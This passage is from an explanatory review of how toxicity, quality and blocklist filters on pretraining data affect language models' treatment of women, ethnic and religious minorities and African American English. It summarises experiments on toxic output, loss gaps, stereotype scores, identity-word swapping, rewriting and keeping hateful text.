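The paper shows that educational filtering changed the stereotypes and probably made some of them less sexual, but it doesn't show that they became weaker overall. Publishing the same association scores for both corpora would have largely answered whether they did, with very little extra computing.

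### Do better models justify the losses?

The main defence of quality classifiers is that they produce better models for the same amount of computing, and the evidence for this is strong. In the FineWeb comparison, training on the educational text raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a wide-ranging exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. After training on 38 billion tokens, the model did about as well on MMLU as one trained on 300 billion tokens of the next-best open corpus.

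These gains partly reflect what the benchmarks measure. If a developer selects text for its value in schools, the model should get better at school exams. Deas and colleagues point out that such benchmarks are unlikely to contain much African American English, so a developer who relies on them won't notice if the model gets worse at it.

To explain why quality classifiers work, Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on web text filtered with several sets of reference text, including instructions for chatbots and answers from Reddit. Accuracy on science questions generally rose as the filters got stricter. But the models often didn't get better at predicting the reference text, and with two of the reference sets, strict filtering made them worse at it than no filtering did.

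That shouldn't happen if the classifiers work by finding text like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from removing text that resembles the noisy bulk of the web. This supports the claim that filtering removes junk, but it weakens the case for rejecting a page because it is unlike Wikipedia, since resembling the reference text isn't what improves the model.

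Another argument for quality classifiers is that they remove spam and pornography, which would help the groups that such pages portray badly. The weaker link between religion and dating suggests some benefit of this kind. But FineWeb's developers blocked a list of adult websites before applying the educational classifier, so most of the credit for removing pornography should go to the blocklist, which takes less compute.

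The argument that filtering saves computing costs is weakest for very small groups. FineWeb contains roughly 13 million documents labelled African American English, and adding all of them to FineWeb-Edu would increase its document count by less than 1%. Even if most of them are junk, removing them could hardly account for the gains on MMLU and ARC. The benefits of quality filtering are good reasons to remove the billions of worthless pages on the web, but they don't show that a developer has to lose the little genuine dialect writing mixed in with them.

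## Is a model trained on filtered text more or less biased?

Filtering out toxic text makes a model write less abuse, including abuse about gender, race and religion. It also makes the model worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities, and text in African American English. The effect of filtering on stereotypes is much less clear. They weakened in one small experiment, but there seems to be no similar test of religious stereotypes in particular.

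Counting removed documents can't show how filtering affects a model's behaviour, because a model trained on a third less text about a group might still do well, or it might do badly. Training matched models with and without the filter would test this, but it is expensive, and some researchers stop at the counts. Stranisci and Hardmeier, for example, leave the behaviour of models trained on filtered text to future work.

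### Less abuse in the output

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each. One used all of C4. The other three used only documents that scored at most 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively, on Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a classifier to a word list.

These thresholds are very strict. Welbl and colleagues say thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 are advisable for moderating comments, and only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more. Yet the loosest of the three filters removed 15% of the documents and the strictest removed 78%. Nearly all the text they removed probably wasn't toxic, even by Perspective's own scores.

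To measure toxic output, the researchers had each model continue the openings of 100,000 web sentences, 25 times per opening. They also had it write without a prompt. The table shows how often at least one of 25 attempts scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Highest score allowed in training | Documents kept | After a toxic prompt | After a harmless prompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
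| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

With prompts, the loosest filter achieved more than half of the total improvement but removed less than a fifth as many documents as the strictest filter.

Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the output, so the models might only have learned to avoid text that Perspective scores as toxic. Welbl and colleagues therefore had people rate 300 continuations for each method they tested. The human toxicity ratings fell too, which is good evidence that the improvement was real. But after strong interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as highly toxic were false alarms.

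Many of those alarms involve identity words. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% of the standard model's mention "gay", compared with 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. For "muslim", the shares are 3.9% and 11.7%.

These figures don't mean that the filtered model insults gay people or Muslims more often. Suppose 41 of every 1,000 flagged continuations mention "gay", and filtering removes 90% of the others. The same 41 then make up 30% of the flagged continuations that remain. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% of them harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. A developer who kept filtering to push the score towards zero would risk mostly removing mentions of these groups.

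### What the filtered models predict less well

The most strictly filtered model had about the same loss as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. The next table shows the loss on C4 documents at both ends of the toxicity scale and on Wikipedia articles.

| Highest score allowed in training | Least toxic documents | Most toxic documents | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
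| No limit | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

A higher loss on toxic documents is more or less the filter's purpose. The disadvantage to minority groups shows up in harmless text, such as the Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses that Welbl and colleagues used to test for gender bias. Before filtering, the model's loss was practically equal for the two genders, at 3.414 on sentences about women and 3.412 on sentences about men. Filtering created a gender gap on this measure, with a higher loss on sentences about women.

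Filtering also raised the loss more on sentences about ethnic minorities than on those about European Americans, and most on those about Hispanic Americans. But the standard model's loss was lowest on sentences about Hispanic Americans, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. The filtered model therefore still predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans, unless filtering raised the loss on them by over 0.22 more.

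The standard model already predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. The Perspective classifier gives tweets in African American English an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for White-aligned English. Even the loosest of the three filters would therefore remove a tweet with an average score in either dialect. Such filters remove a lot of informal writing, and speakers of African American English lose more because the classifier tends to mislabel their dialect as abuse.

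Some of these gaps might come from the smaller amount of training text rather than from which text was kept. A model trained on 22% of the documents has fewer examples of everything, which could hurt it most on rare kinds of writing. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 22% of C4, which would show how large this effect is. The smaller amount of text is less likely to explain the gender gap, because the standard model predicted both sets of sentences equally well.

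### The same filter helped and harmed the same group

Welbl and colleagues also used the tweets as prompts and had people rate what the models wrote next, with 0 for harmless and 1 for toxic. After prompts in African American English, the average rating fell from 0.11 for the standard model to 0.02 for the most strictly filtered one. After White-aligned prompts, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The filter made the model's replies to African American English less toxic but also made the model worse at predicting the dialect.

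The ratings are somewhat uncertain because they cover only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. The fall from 0.11 to 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.05, so it could be due to chance. The evidence for a fall is stronger when the two dialects are considered together. There is no real evidence that the filter reduced toxicity more for one dialect than for the other.

According to Perspective's automatic scores, the filtered model was still more likely to write something toxic after prompts in African American English (22% against 14%), but the human raters found no such difference. Perspective may have scored the model's text as more toxic because it continued in the dialect of the prompt.

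Welbl and colleagues say that they don't address stereotypes, which a model can express in perfectly polite prose.

### Why a small loss gap can hide a large bias

A small loss gap doesn't show that a group is unharmed, because a filter on a model's output can raise the loss only by a limited amount, as Welbl and colleagues prove.

Suppose a model writes a text x with probability p(x), and a filter accepts it with probability c(x), which is never less than ε. If the filter rejects the text, the model tries again. The probability that the whole system ends up producing x is:

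q(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

Here Z is the average acceptance rate. It can't be more than 1, so dividing by it can't make q(x) smaller. Since c(x) is at least ε, q(x) is at least ε × p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives:

rise in loss per token ≤ −(1/n) × ln ε

For a text of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014 if the filter accepts a quarter of the texts about actresses and all texts about anything else. It is still only 0.18 if the filter accepts one in 100 million texts about actresses.

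The limit is so low because the loss is an average over tokens, while the filter acts once per document. Filtering makes the system less likely to produce a text about an actress, but it doesn't make any particular word in that text much harder to predict.

Welbl and colleagues tried a filter that picks the least toxic of four attempts. They calculated that it raised the loss by at most 0.12 for text about actors and 0.13 for text about actresses. These limits would be similarly low for a classifier that flagged every mention of an actress, so they don't rule out bias against actresses.

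Similar reasoning applies to filters on training data, though the proof doesn't directly cover them. Suppose a developer deletes three-quarters of the documents about actresses at random, and a model learns the remaining corpus perfectly. It will write about actresses roughly a quarter as often as before, but its loss on 100-token documents about them will rise by only about 0.014 per token. Real models learn imperfectly and do worse on subjects with less training text, which is presumably why Welbl and colleagues found gaps at all. Counting how often each model mentions a group would test more directly whether the group has disappeared from its writing.

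### Removing toxicity from a finished model

Instead of filtering the pretraining text, a developer can try to make a finished model less toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* tests four ways of doing so on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019:

- training it further on non-toxic comments;
- adjusting its internal values as it writes, using a toxicity classifier (a method called PPLM);
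- combining its predictions with those of a smaller model trained to avoid toxicity (GeDi);
- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic.

Unlike Welbl and colleagues' test of dialects, this experiment used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English, so differences in topic can't explain its results. The researchers also collected 1,000 harmless tweets that mention minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

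PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets (a rise in loss of 0.74) and by 4.3 on the tweets mentioning minorities (a rise of 1.46). The tweets weren't matched by topic, so part of this difference may reflect what they discussed. Still, this is one of the few results that include harmless text about a religious minority, though the researchers grouped it with text about other minorities.

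Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, that ratio rose to almost 400. A model damaged that badly would be useless for most purposes, so the ratio is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size in a real product.

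Crowdworkers also compared the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they lowered quality more after prompts in African American English. The difference was largest for staying on topic, where crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations only half as often after African American English prompts as after White-aligned ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were 50 prompts per dialect.

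Further training on non-toxic comments is the closest of the four to filtering a corpus. It reduced fluency less than the others did, but it still made the model more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. The paper also cites Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. A chatbot like that would pass many tests for anti-Muslim stereotypes because it would never write anything about Muslims.

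### Hostility about gender, race and religion

The best evidence on how C4's blocklist affects a model is in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, sources and filtering. Their starting version of C4 had not been filtered with the blocklist, so they could test the blocklist's effect separately.

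They gave the models prompts about gender, race and religion, generated 50 continuations of each, and counted those that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. The table gives the results for C4, with 95% margins of error.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.9% ± 0.7 |
| C4's blocklist | 78.6% | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 3.1% ± 0.6 |
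| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 2.4% ± 0.5 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 1.8% ± 0.4 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 1.2% ± 0.3 |

The blocklist reduced toxic continuations by about 40%, and it did at least as well on the Pile, where they fell from 4.6% to 2.5%. Although the list removes plenty of inoffensive writing about minorities, it makes a model less hostile when it writes about gender, race and religion. But filtering C4 using Perspective with a threshold of 0.7 worked about as well while removing only two-thirds as much text, so it is hard to defend the list on the grounds that it reduces toxicity.

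The score is an average over all the groups, so it can't show which groups benefited. If toxic continuations fell from 3% to 0% for Christians and stayed at 6% for Muslims, the average for the two would improve from 4.5% to 3%, although the gap between them had doubled. Perspective graded the output, and no human raters checked its grades. It measures rudeness, threats and insults, so a calm story about a Muslim terrorist might well get a low toxicity score.

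Filtering also made models worse at recognising hate speech, which matters to minority groups. Longpre and colleagues trained the models further for this task, then tested them on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The strictest toxicity filter on C4 lowered scores on two sets of deliberately difficult examples from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. On a third set, which concentrates on subtle prejudice against minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

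Longpre and colleagues got the best results at recognising hate speech by removing the least toxic text from the training data instead of the most toxic. They removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, and the resulting model did better than the standard one on all the tests, though it also wrote slightly more toxic text. A developer who wants a model for moderating abuse therefore has a reason not to filter its training data for toxicity, even if the same data would be a poor choice for a chatbot.

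### Do stereotypes get weaker?

Few researchers have trained matched models and tested them for stereotypes. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, made this practical by using very small training corpora. Their models are similar to BERT but are trained on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, conversation, Wikipedia and other text. Training one takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

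Two classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences in this corpus as toxic or hateful. Trhlik and colleagues trained models on four versions of the text:

1. The original corpus.
2. A corpus without the toxic sentences.
3. A corpus without an equal number of non-toxic sentences.
4. A corpus in which a large language model had rewritten the toxic sentences politely, keeping their meaning where possible.

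Bias here is the average of the models' scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Removing the toxic sentences from the training text significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the non-toxic ones similarly harmed performance but didn't reduce bias as much.

The third version is important because better models tend to have higher bias scores. The correlation between performance and bias was 0.75 across 16 standard models and 0.83 across nine small ones, so a filter that only made a model worse would probably lower its bias score too. Comparing the second and third versions largely rules out worse performance as the explanation for a lower bias score. This makes the comparison the most direct evidence so far that removing toxic text can weaken stereotypes.

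The rewritten corpus contained almost no toxic sentences, but training on it reduced bias surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have added the language model's own biases. Alternatively, the stereotypes may have survived the rewriting, since a polite version of "women are too stupid to drive" may still claim that women drive badly. If so, the harm comes more from what the sentences claim than from their rudeness.

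Another possible explanation for the fall in bias is less encouraging. Toxic sentences probably mention women and minorities unusually often, so removing them may leave the model knowing less about those groups. The model would then have weaker preferences between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences, which would move its score towards the ideal of 50. Removing random harmless sentences doesn't test for this. A better control would remove harmless sentences that mention these groups as often as the toxic ones do. If bias fell just as much, the improvement would come from the groups being under-represented in the training data.

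We can learn almost nothing about religious bias from the experiment, because Trhlik and colleagues combine all types of bias into one score and their corpus barely mentions religious minorities. Words for Muslims make up 0.007% of the corpus (about 7,000 words) and words for Jews 0.008% (about 8,000). The corpus also isn't a web scrape, and the models fill in blanks instead of writing text. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such models to find promising methods, then confirming the results on larger ones.

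### Quality filters

Longpre and colleagues also found that quality filters made models more toxic. They used a classifier Google had developed for its own models, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, the share of toxic continuations rose from 3.4% without filtering to between 3.8% and 4.3%, depending on the threshold. One possible reason is that books scored highly for quality but contain a lot of profanity and sexual content.

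This increase may be mostly noise. The margins of error overlap, and removing the highest-quality text instead also raised the figure, to 4.1%. The figure for unfiltered C4 was 3.9% in the experiments on toxicity filters but 3.4% in those on quality filters. Compared with 3.9%, the quality filters made hardly any difference.

Yahia and colleagues found that filtering had no consistent effect on CrowS-Pairs stereotype scores for two corpora. On StereoSet, keeping only the top tenth of documents raised the score by 2.0 points for one corpus and 1.0 for the other.

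Chance could produce most of these changes. The overall scores of ten Pythia models trained on identical text had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Two such models would typically differ by about 1.4 times as much, or 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.2 on StereoSet. Only one of the four changes, a rise of 3.7 points on CrowS-Pairs, is more than twice the typical difference.

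Mixing a strictly filtered corpus with a less filtered one gave similarly erratic results. As the strictly filtered share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, the StereoSet scores were 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%. If quality filtering had a strong effect on stereotypes, the scores should have moved steadily in one direction. To detect a weak effect, researchers would need to train several models on each corpus.

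### Would larger models behave the same way?

The largest model in these filtering experiments has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind current chatbots. There is some evidence that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models of many sizes. Their largest filtered model was only about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering set smaller models back less.

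If the same is true of text about minority groups, a filter that removes too much of it would put large models further behind than the experiments suggest. But Rathi and Radford tried to remove an entire subject, and they removed individual tokens, which they found more effective than removing documents. A toxicity filter leaves many documents about women or Muslims in place, and a large model may learn enough from those to make up for the missing ones. We can't tell which effect would be stronger without matched training runs at a larger scale.

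## Can data be cleaned without costing minority groups?

Developers could avoid much of the harm filters do to minority groups' text by checking how much harmless text about each group a filter removes. The alternatives to deleting text are less certain. Swapping identity words weakens some gender stereotypes but introduces made-up facts, rewriting pages erases their authors' style, and keeping hateful text makes a model more hostile until later training corrects it. Researchers have tested almost none of these methods on religious stereotypes.

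### Checking a filter's mistakes by group

Suppose a filter removes 5% of the harmless documents about Christians and 10% of those about Muslims. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, a developer would need about 430 harmless documents about each group, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

People would have to confirm that the documents are harmless, but this costs far less than training a large model. The developer could then change the threshold or retrain the classifier with additional harmless examples, as Jigsaw did for words like "gay".

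It is better to equalise the removal rates for harmless text than the overall removal rates, as long as the filter still catches the hostile text. If more of the text about one group is pornography or abuse, equal overall rates would leave more of it in the data about that group.

Some developers set a separate threshold for each group. Manoj and colleagues did this by language when they generated a training corpus in ten Indian languages. They dropped text that a simple language model predicted poorly, with a cutoff based on other text in the same language. The filter still flagged more than 10% of the text in some languages, including Tamil and Bengali, partly because the text contained English names.

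Separate thresholds are riskier for dialects than for languages, because programs are much worse at identifying dialects. A more lenient threshold for pages labelled African American English would mostly let in search terms and lists of rappers. Testing a single threshold on several groups avoids this problem, because only the test documents need reliable labels.

Dolma's toxicity filter deletes sentences instead of whole documents, which also reduces how much text is lost to mistakes. One false alarm in a blog post of 100 sentences removes one sentence instead of the whole post. But a classifier that scores one sentence at a time can't distinguish an author's own insult from one the author is quoting.

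A better classifier might separate text about harm from text that does harm. The one in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) labels each page as safe, topical or toxic in five categories of harm. It scored 0.85 out of 1 at detecting toxic pages, on a measure that combines the share of flagged pages that are toxic with the share of toxic pages it flags. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged were reporting on harm. These could well include news stories about attacks on mosques or gay bars, so its mistakes may still affect minorities heavily.

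*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2025) proposes filtering repeatedly, with each new model cleaning the corpus for the next. Young proves that harmful content shrinks with every round even if the filter never improves, but hasn't tested the idea by training models. Mistakes would also add up over the rounds. If each round wrongly removed 5% of the remaining harmless text about one group and 1% of the rest, five rounds would leave 77% of that group's harmless text and 95% of everyone else's.

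### Swapping identity words

Developers can also edit the corpus so that each trait appears equally often with each group. If 80% of the nurses in a corpus are "she" and a program swaps the pronoun in a fraction s of the sentences, then:

share of "she" = 0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s = 0.8 − 0.6s

Swapping half the sentences gives an even split, while swapping all of them gives 20%, which reverses the stereotype. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports this kind of reversal in BERT after further training on swapped sentences alone. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues instead swapped pronouns at random for 25 BERT models. The average correlation between the models' gender associations and US job statistics fell from 0.42 to 0.26, with almost no change in accuracy.

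In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) extended the method to race and age. They paid 524 crowdworkers to help rewrite 98,583 short texts, for example by changing a woman in the text to a man, and trained a model to imitate the rewriting. They then used that model to edit the whole training corpus of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. In every 256 tokens, it changed one identity word and any other words that had to agree with it.

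The researchers trained a model, FairBERTa, on the edited text and compared it with RoBERTa, using both a 16-gigabyte corpus and the full 160-gigabyte one. HolisticBias measures the percentage of pairs of identity descriptions that a model treats significantly differently, so lower is better. The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50.

| Test | RoBERTa, small | FairBERTa, small | RoBERTa, full | FairBERTa, full |
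|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |

Gender bias fell in all four comparisons, but the results for race and age were mixed. Chance could explain many of the smaller changes. FairBERTa did about as well as RoBERTa on six ordinary language tasks, so the editing didn't noticeably damage its general abilities.

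However, the editing introduced factual errors. One edited passage replaces Queen Victoria with a nonexistent King Victor. The method also weakens every association with a group, including accurate and harmless ones. Qian and colleagues cite evidence that hate speech detectors trained on similarly edited text raise more false alarms over harmless uses of identity words. Their study took its racial categories from the US census, which counts people of Arab descent as white, and didn't cover religion.

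Simpler substitutions can do more harm. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained BERT further on 100 texts in which phrases like "he or she" replaced gendered words. The model's StereoSet gender score improved from 60.3 to 58.0, but it preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one on 78.7% of items, down from 84.2%. They advise against editing an entire dataset this way.

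Word swapping is also harder in many languages other than English. In Hindi, for example, other words in the sentence have to agree with a noun's gender, so swapping one word can make the sentence ungrammatical (*On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, 2023).

### Rewriting pages with a language model

A language model can rewrite a hostile page to remove the hostility but keep the information. The best evidence on religion comes from Manoj and colleagues, who had models write new Hindi text based on web pages. On their test of stereotypes about Hindus and Muslims, the score fell from 1.43 for the web pages to 1.14 for textbook-style passages based on them.

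Elsewhere in the same paper, Hindi textbook-style text has scores of 1.30 and 1.34, presumably from different samples. If scores can vary that much between samples, much of the improvement from 1.43 to 1.14 could be due to chance. Other styles also showed strong religious stereotypes, with scores of 1.39 for blog posts and 1.73 for how-to guides. Gender bias reached 1.58 in stories, and caste bias ranged from 0.56 to 1.09.

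This process is also closer to writing new text than to cleaning old text. The Indian-language source documents averaged 186 words and the generated ones 460, so the models supplied much of the wording and possibly some of the bias.

In a small follow-up, the team replaced about 20 biased passages for each religious term with passages that reversed the stereotype, linking Islam with good qualities and Hinduism with bad ones. The score fell only from 1.34 to 1.29. Replacing many more passages might reduce it further, but would also add many insults to Hindus to the corpus.

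In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested rewriting by training 1.7-billion-parameter models. They rated the harmfulness of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, had a language model rewrite those rated 1 to 3, and turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after safety training followed by further training on school maths problems.

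| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly less safe than leaving them all in, while adding the rewritten pages made it safer. But the test covered requests for things such as malware and fraud as well as discrimination, and the researchers didn't measure bias. In the BabyLM experiment described earlier, which did measure bias, politely rewriting toxic sentences reduced stereotypes surprisingly little.

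An example in the paper shows how much detail can be lost in rewriting. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and says that the victims were Black. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child about "some people hanging from trees". The excerpt that Maini and colleagues print mentions racism but omits the place, the date and the victims' race, and it adds the trees, which aren't in the original.

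Rewriting a minority group's text can be almost as bad as deleting it. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) warns that repeated training on generated text can eliminate the rare words and constructions that often make a dialect distinctive. A blog post in African American English might keep its subject after rewriting, but the corpus would lose an example of how its author writes.

### Keeping the text and correcting the model

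Meta's *Llama 2* report says the company did little filtering of its pretraining data because it wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. Meta also expected a model trained on data that included hate speech to be better at recognising it. The company relied on post-training to make its chatbot safe.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested an extreme version of this approach. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the corpus. They expected a model trained on more toxic text to represent toxicity more distinctly, which would make toxicity easier to suppress without affecting anything else.

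To study this, they measured how much the model's internal representation of one feature overlaps with the others:

overlap of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Here each v is the unit vector representing a feature inside the model. An overlap of 0 means a feature is separate from the others, and 1 means it shares its direction with another feature. In a tiny artificial model, a rare feature's overlap fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

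They then tried several corrections on the real models, using prompts about 13 demographic groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities. The table gives Perspective's toxicity score for the output, from 0 to 100. Steering means adjusting the model's internal numerical values as it generates text.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A request to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
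| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on which answers are better | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction left that model less toxic than the one trained only on C4. The difference was small when the correction was training on example answers and large when it was steering. Adding more than 10% 4chan text gave no consistent further benefit.

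These results are encouraging for moderating abusive language, but they don't show that this approach protects minority groups from stereotypes. Perspective, which scored the output, can easily miss a polite stereotype. The experiment also added mostly hateful text, whereas the best reason to filter lightly is to keep the harmless text that filters remove by mistake. A developer could keep harmless text, such as a gay couple's wedding blog, without adding hateful text from 4chan.

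Leaving hate speech in pretraining data also harms the groups it targets. Anyone can download an open pretrained model and use it without correcting it, and corrections can be incomplete or fail to last. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, the standard model complied with harmful requests nearly four times as often after harmless training on maths. After OpenAI's post-training, Muslim names still led to violent stories more often than the label "Muslim" did.

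A compromise is to keep hostile text but label it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker throughout pages they rated unsafe. As the model generated text, their program discarded possible continuations likely to lead to the marker. Combined with the other changes in the table above, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8%.

The labels still depend on a classifier. If it often marks harmless pages about gay people as unsafe, the model may learn to avoid the subject. An audit of removal rates would miss this because the pages would still be in the corpus.

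### Do large models need filters at all?

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, May 2026) challenges the assumption that models need quality filters. The researchers trained models of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on what was left of it after each of five filters. The filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text.

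The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any of the five filters. One reason is that filtered text runs out. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a model had to train on the same text repeatedly.

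Adding random strings of letters to the training data also did large models little harm. Adding web pages with their words in random order improved the 330-million-parameter model, probably because it could still learn which words appear together. If large models can learn from scrambled pages, there is little reason to think that pages in nonstandard English would harm them.

Models trained on unfiltered text need a lot of computing to outperform those trained on filtered text. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model had to train on the unfiltered text about ten times before it outperformed one trained on text filtered with common rules. Mohri and colleagues project that, for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would become the better choice at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering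 to remain important when computing is limited.

This weakens the claim that building a good model requires discarding the writing of groups whose text scores low on quality. A developer with spare computing power could already loosen the filters most likely to remove such text. One of the five filters kept only pages identified as English, so dropping that filter would also bring back text in minority languages.

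But the study mainly measured loss on C4, on the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu and on a set of generated texts, none of which contains much dialect writing. It didn't measure bias, and it didn't test a toxicity classifier or any post-training. The results therefore show that discarded text can help a model predict mainstream English, but not whether it improves predictions of minority groups' text or strengthens stereotypes.

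The researchers expect text to do harm if it teaches a model something false. To measure how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions, including some on world religions. A language model judged that an average of 5.89 pages per religion question supported the correct answer and none contradicted it. This is reassuring about facts such as the date of a festival, but the search didn't measure how often web pages call Muslims terrorists.

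A larger model won't necessarily ignore biased text. A fluent article linking Muslims with terrorism is harder to distinguish from ordinary writing than random strings are. Since training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus, a larger model may learn the association more accurately.

### Adding text by missing groups

Loosening a filter can't restore pages that the crawler never collected. Manoj and colleagues note that Hindi is the world's third most spoken language but isn't among the 20 most common in Common Crawl. The simplest remedy is to repeat the text a group already has. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the benefits diminish after about four repetitions, so repetition can increase a group's share roughly fourfold at most before extra copies become less useful.

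New text is easy to generate, but the evidence that training on it helps is weak. Manoj and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text in Indian languages, then compared three more passes through that text with further training on generated text. On six tests, the two models' scores never differed by more than one percentage point, and several scores were close to chance.

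Training a model on generated dialect could teach it a new stereotype. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models that represent a dialect poorly may produce a caricature of it.

Working with members of the group avoids this problem. They can tell real dialect from imitations, which matters because much of the web text that looks like African American English seems to be imitation. They can also say which uses of a slur are friendly and decide what they are willing to share.

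The main difficulty is the amount of text required. A developer would need about 6 billion tokens, or roughly 45,000 novels, to raise a group's share of a 6-trillion-token corpus by 0.1 percentage points. Small communities can't supply that much, and some people will reasonably refuse to give their writing to AI companies. A smaller collection could still be useful for testing filters, which takes only hundreds of documents.

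Adding text also dilutes the hostile text without removing it. If 100 of the 1,000 documents about a group are hostile, the developer would have to add 1,000 harmless ones to cut the hostile share from 10% to 5%. Removing 53 of the hostile documents would have about the same effect, if the filter could find them without removing harmless ones.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that technical reports had become vaguer about filtering, but some later reports from developers of open models are quite detailed. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the number of documents left after each main step, and a report on a small German model (2026) gives the exact rule used with Shutterstock's word list. These details show how much a filter removes or how it works, but not whose text it removes.

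Manoj and colleagues at Krutrim disclosed more than most in 2025. Their filters flagged 1.13% of the text their own models generated as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable, and 3.40% as low quality. They give rates for each filter and language, acknowledge that their word lists sometimes flag harmless text, and report bias scores for religion, caste and gender. But the removal rates are for generated text, so they don't show how the filters would treat web pages by Muslims or lower-caste Hindus.

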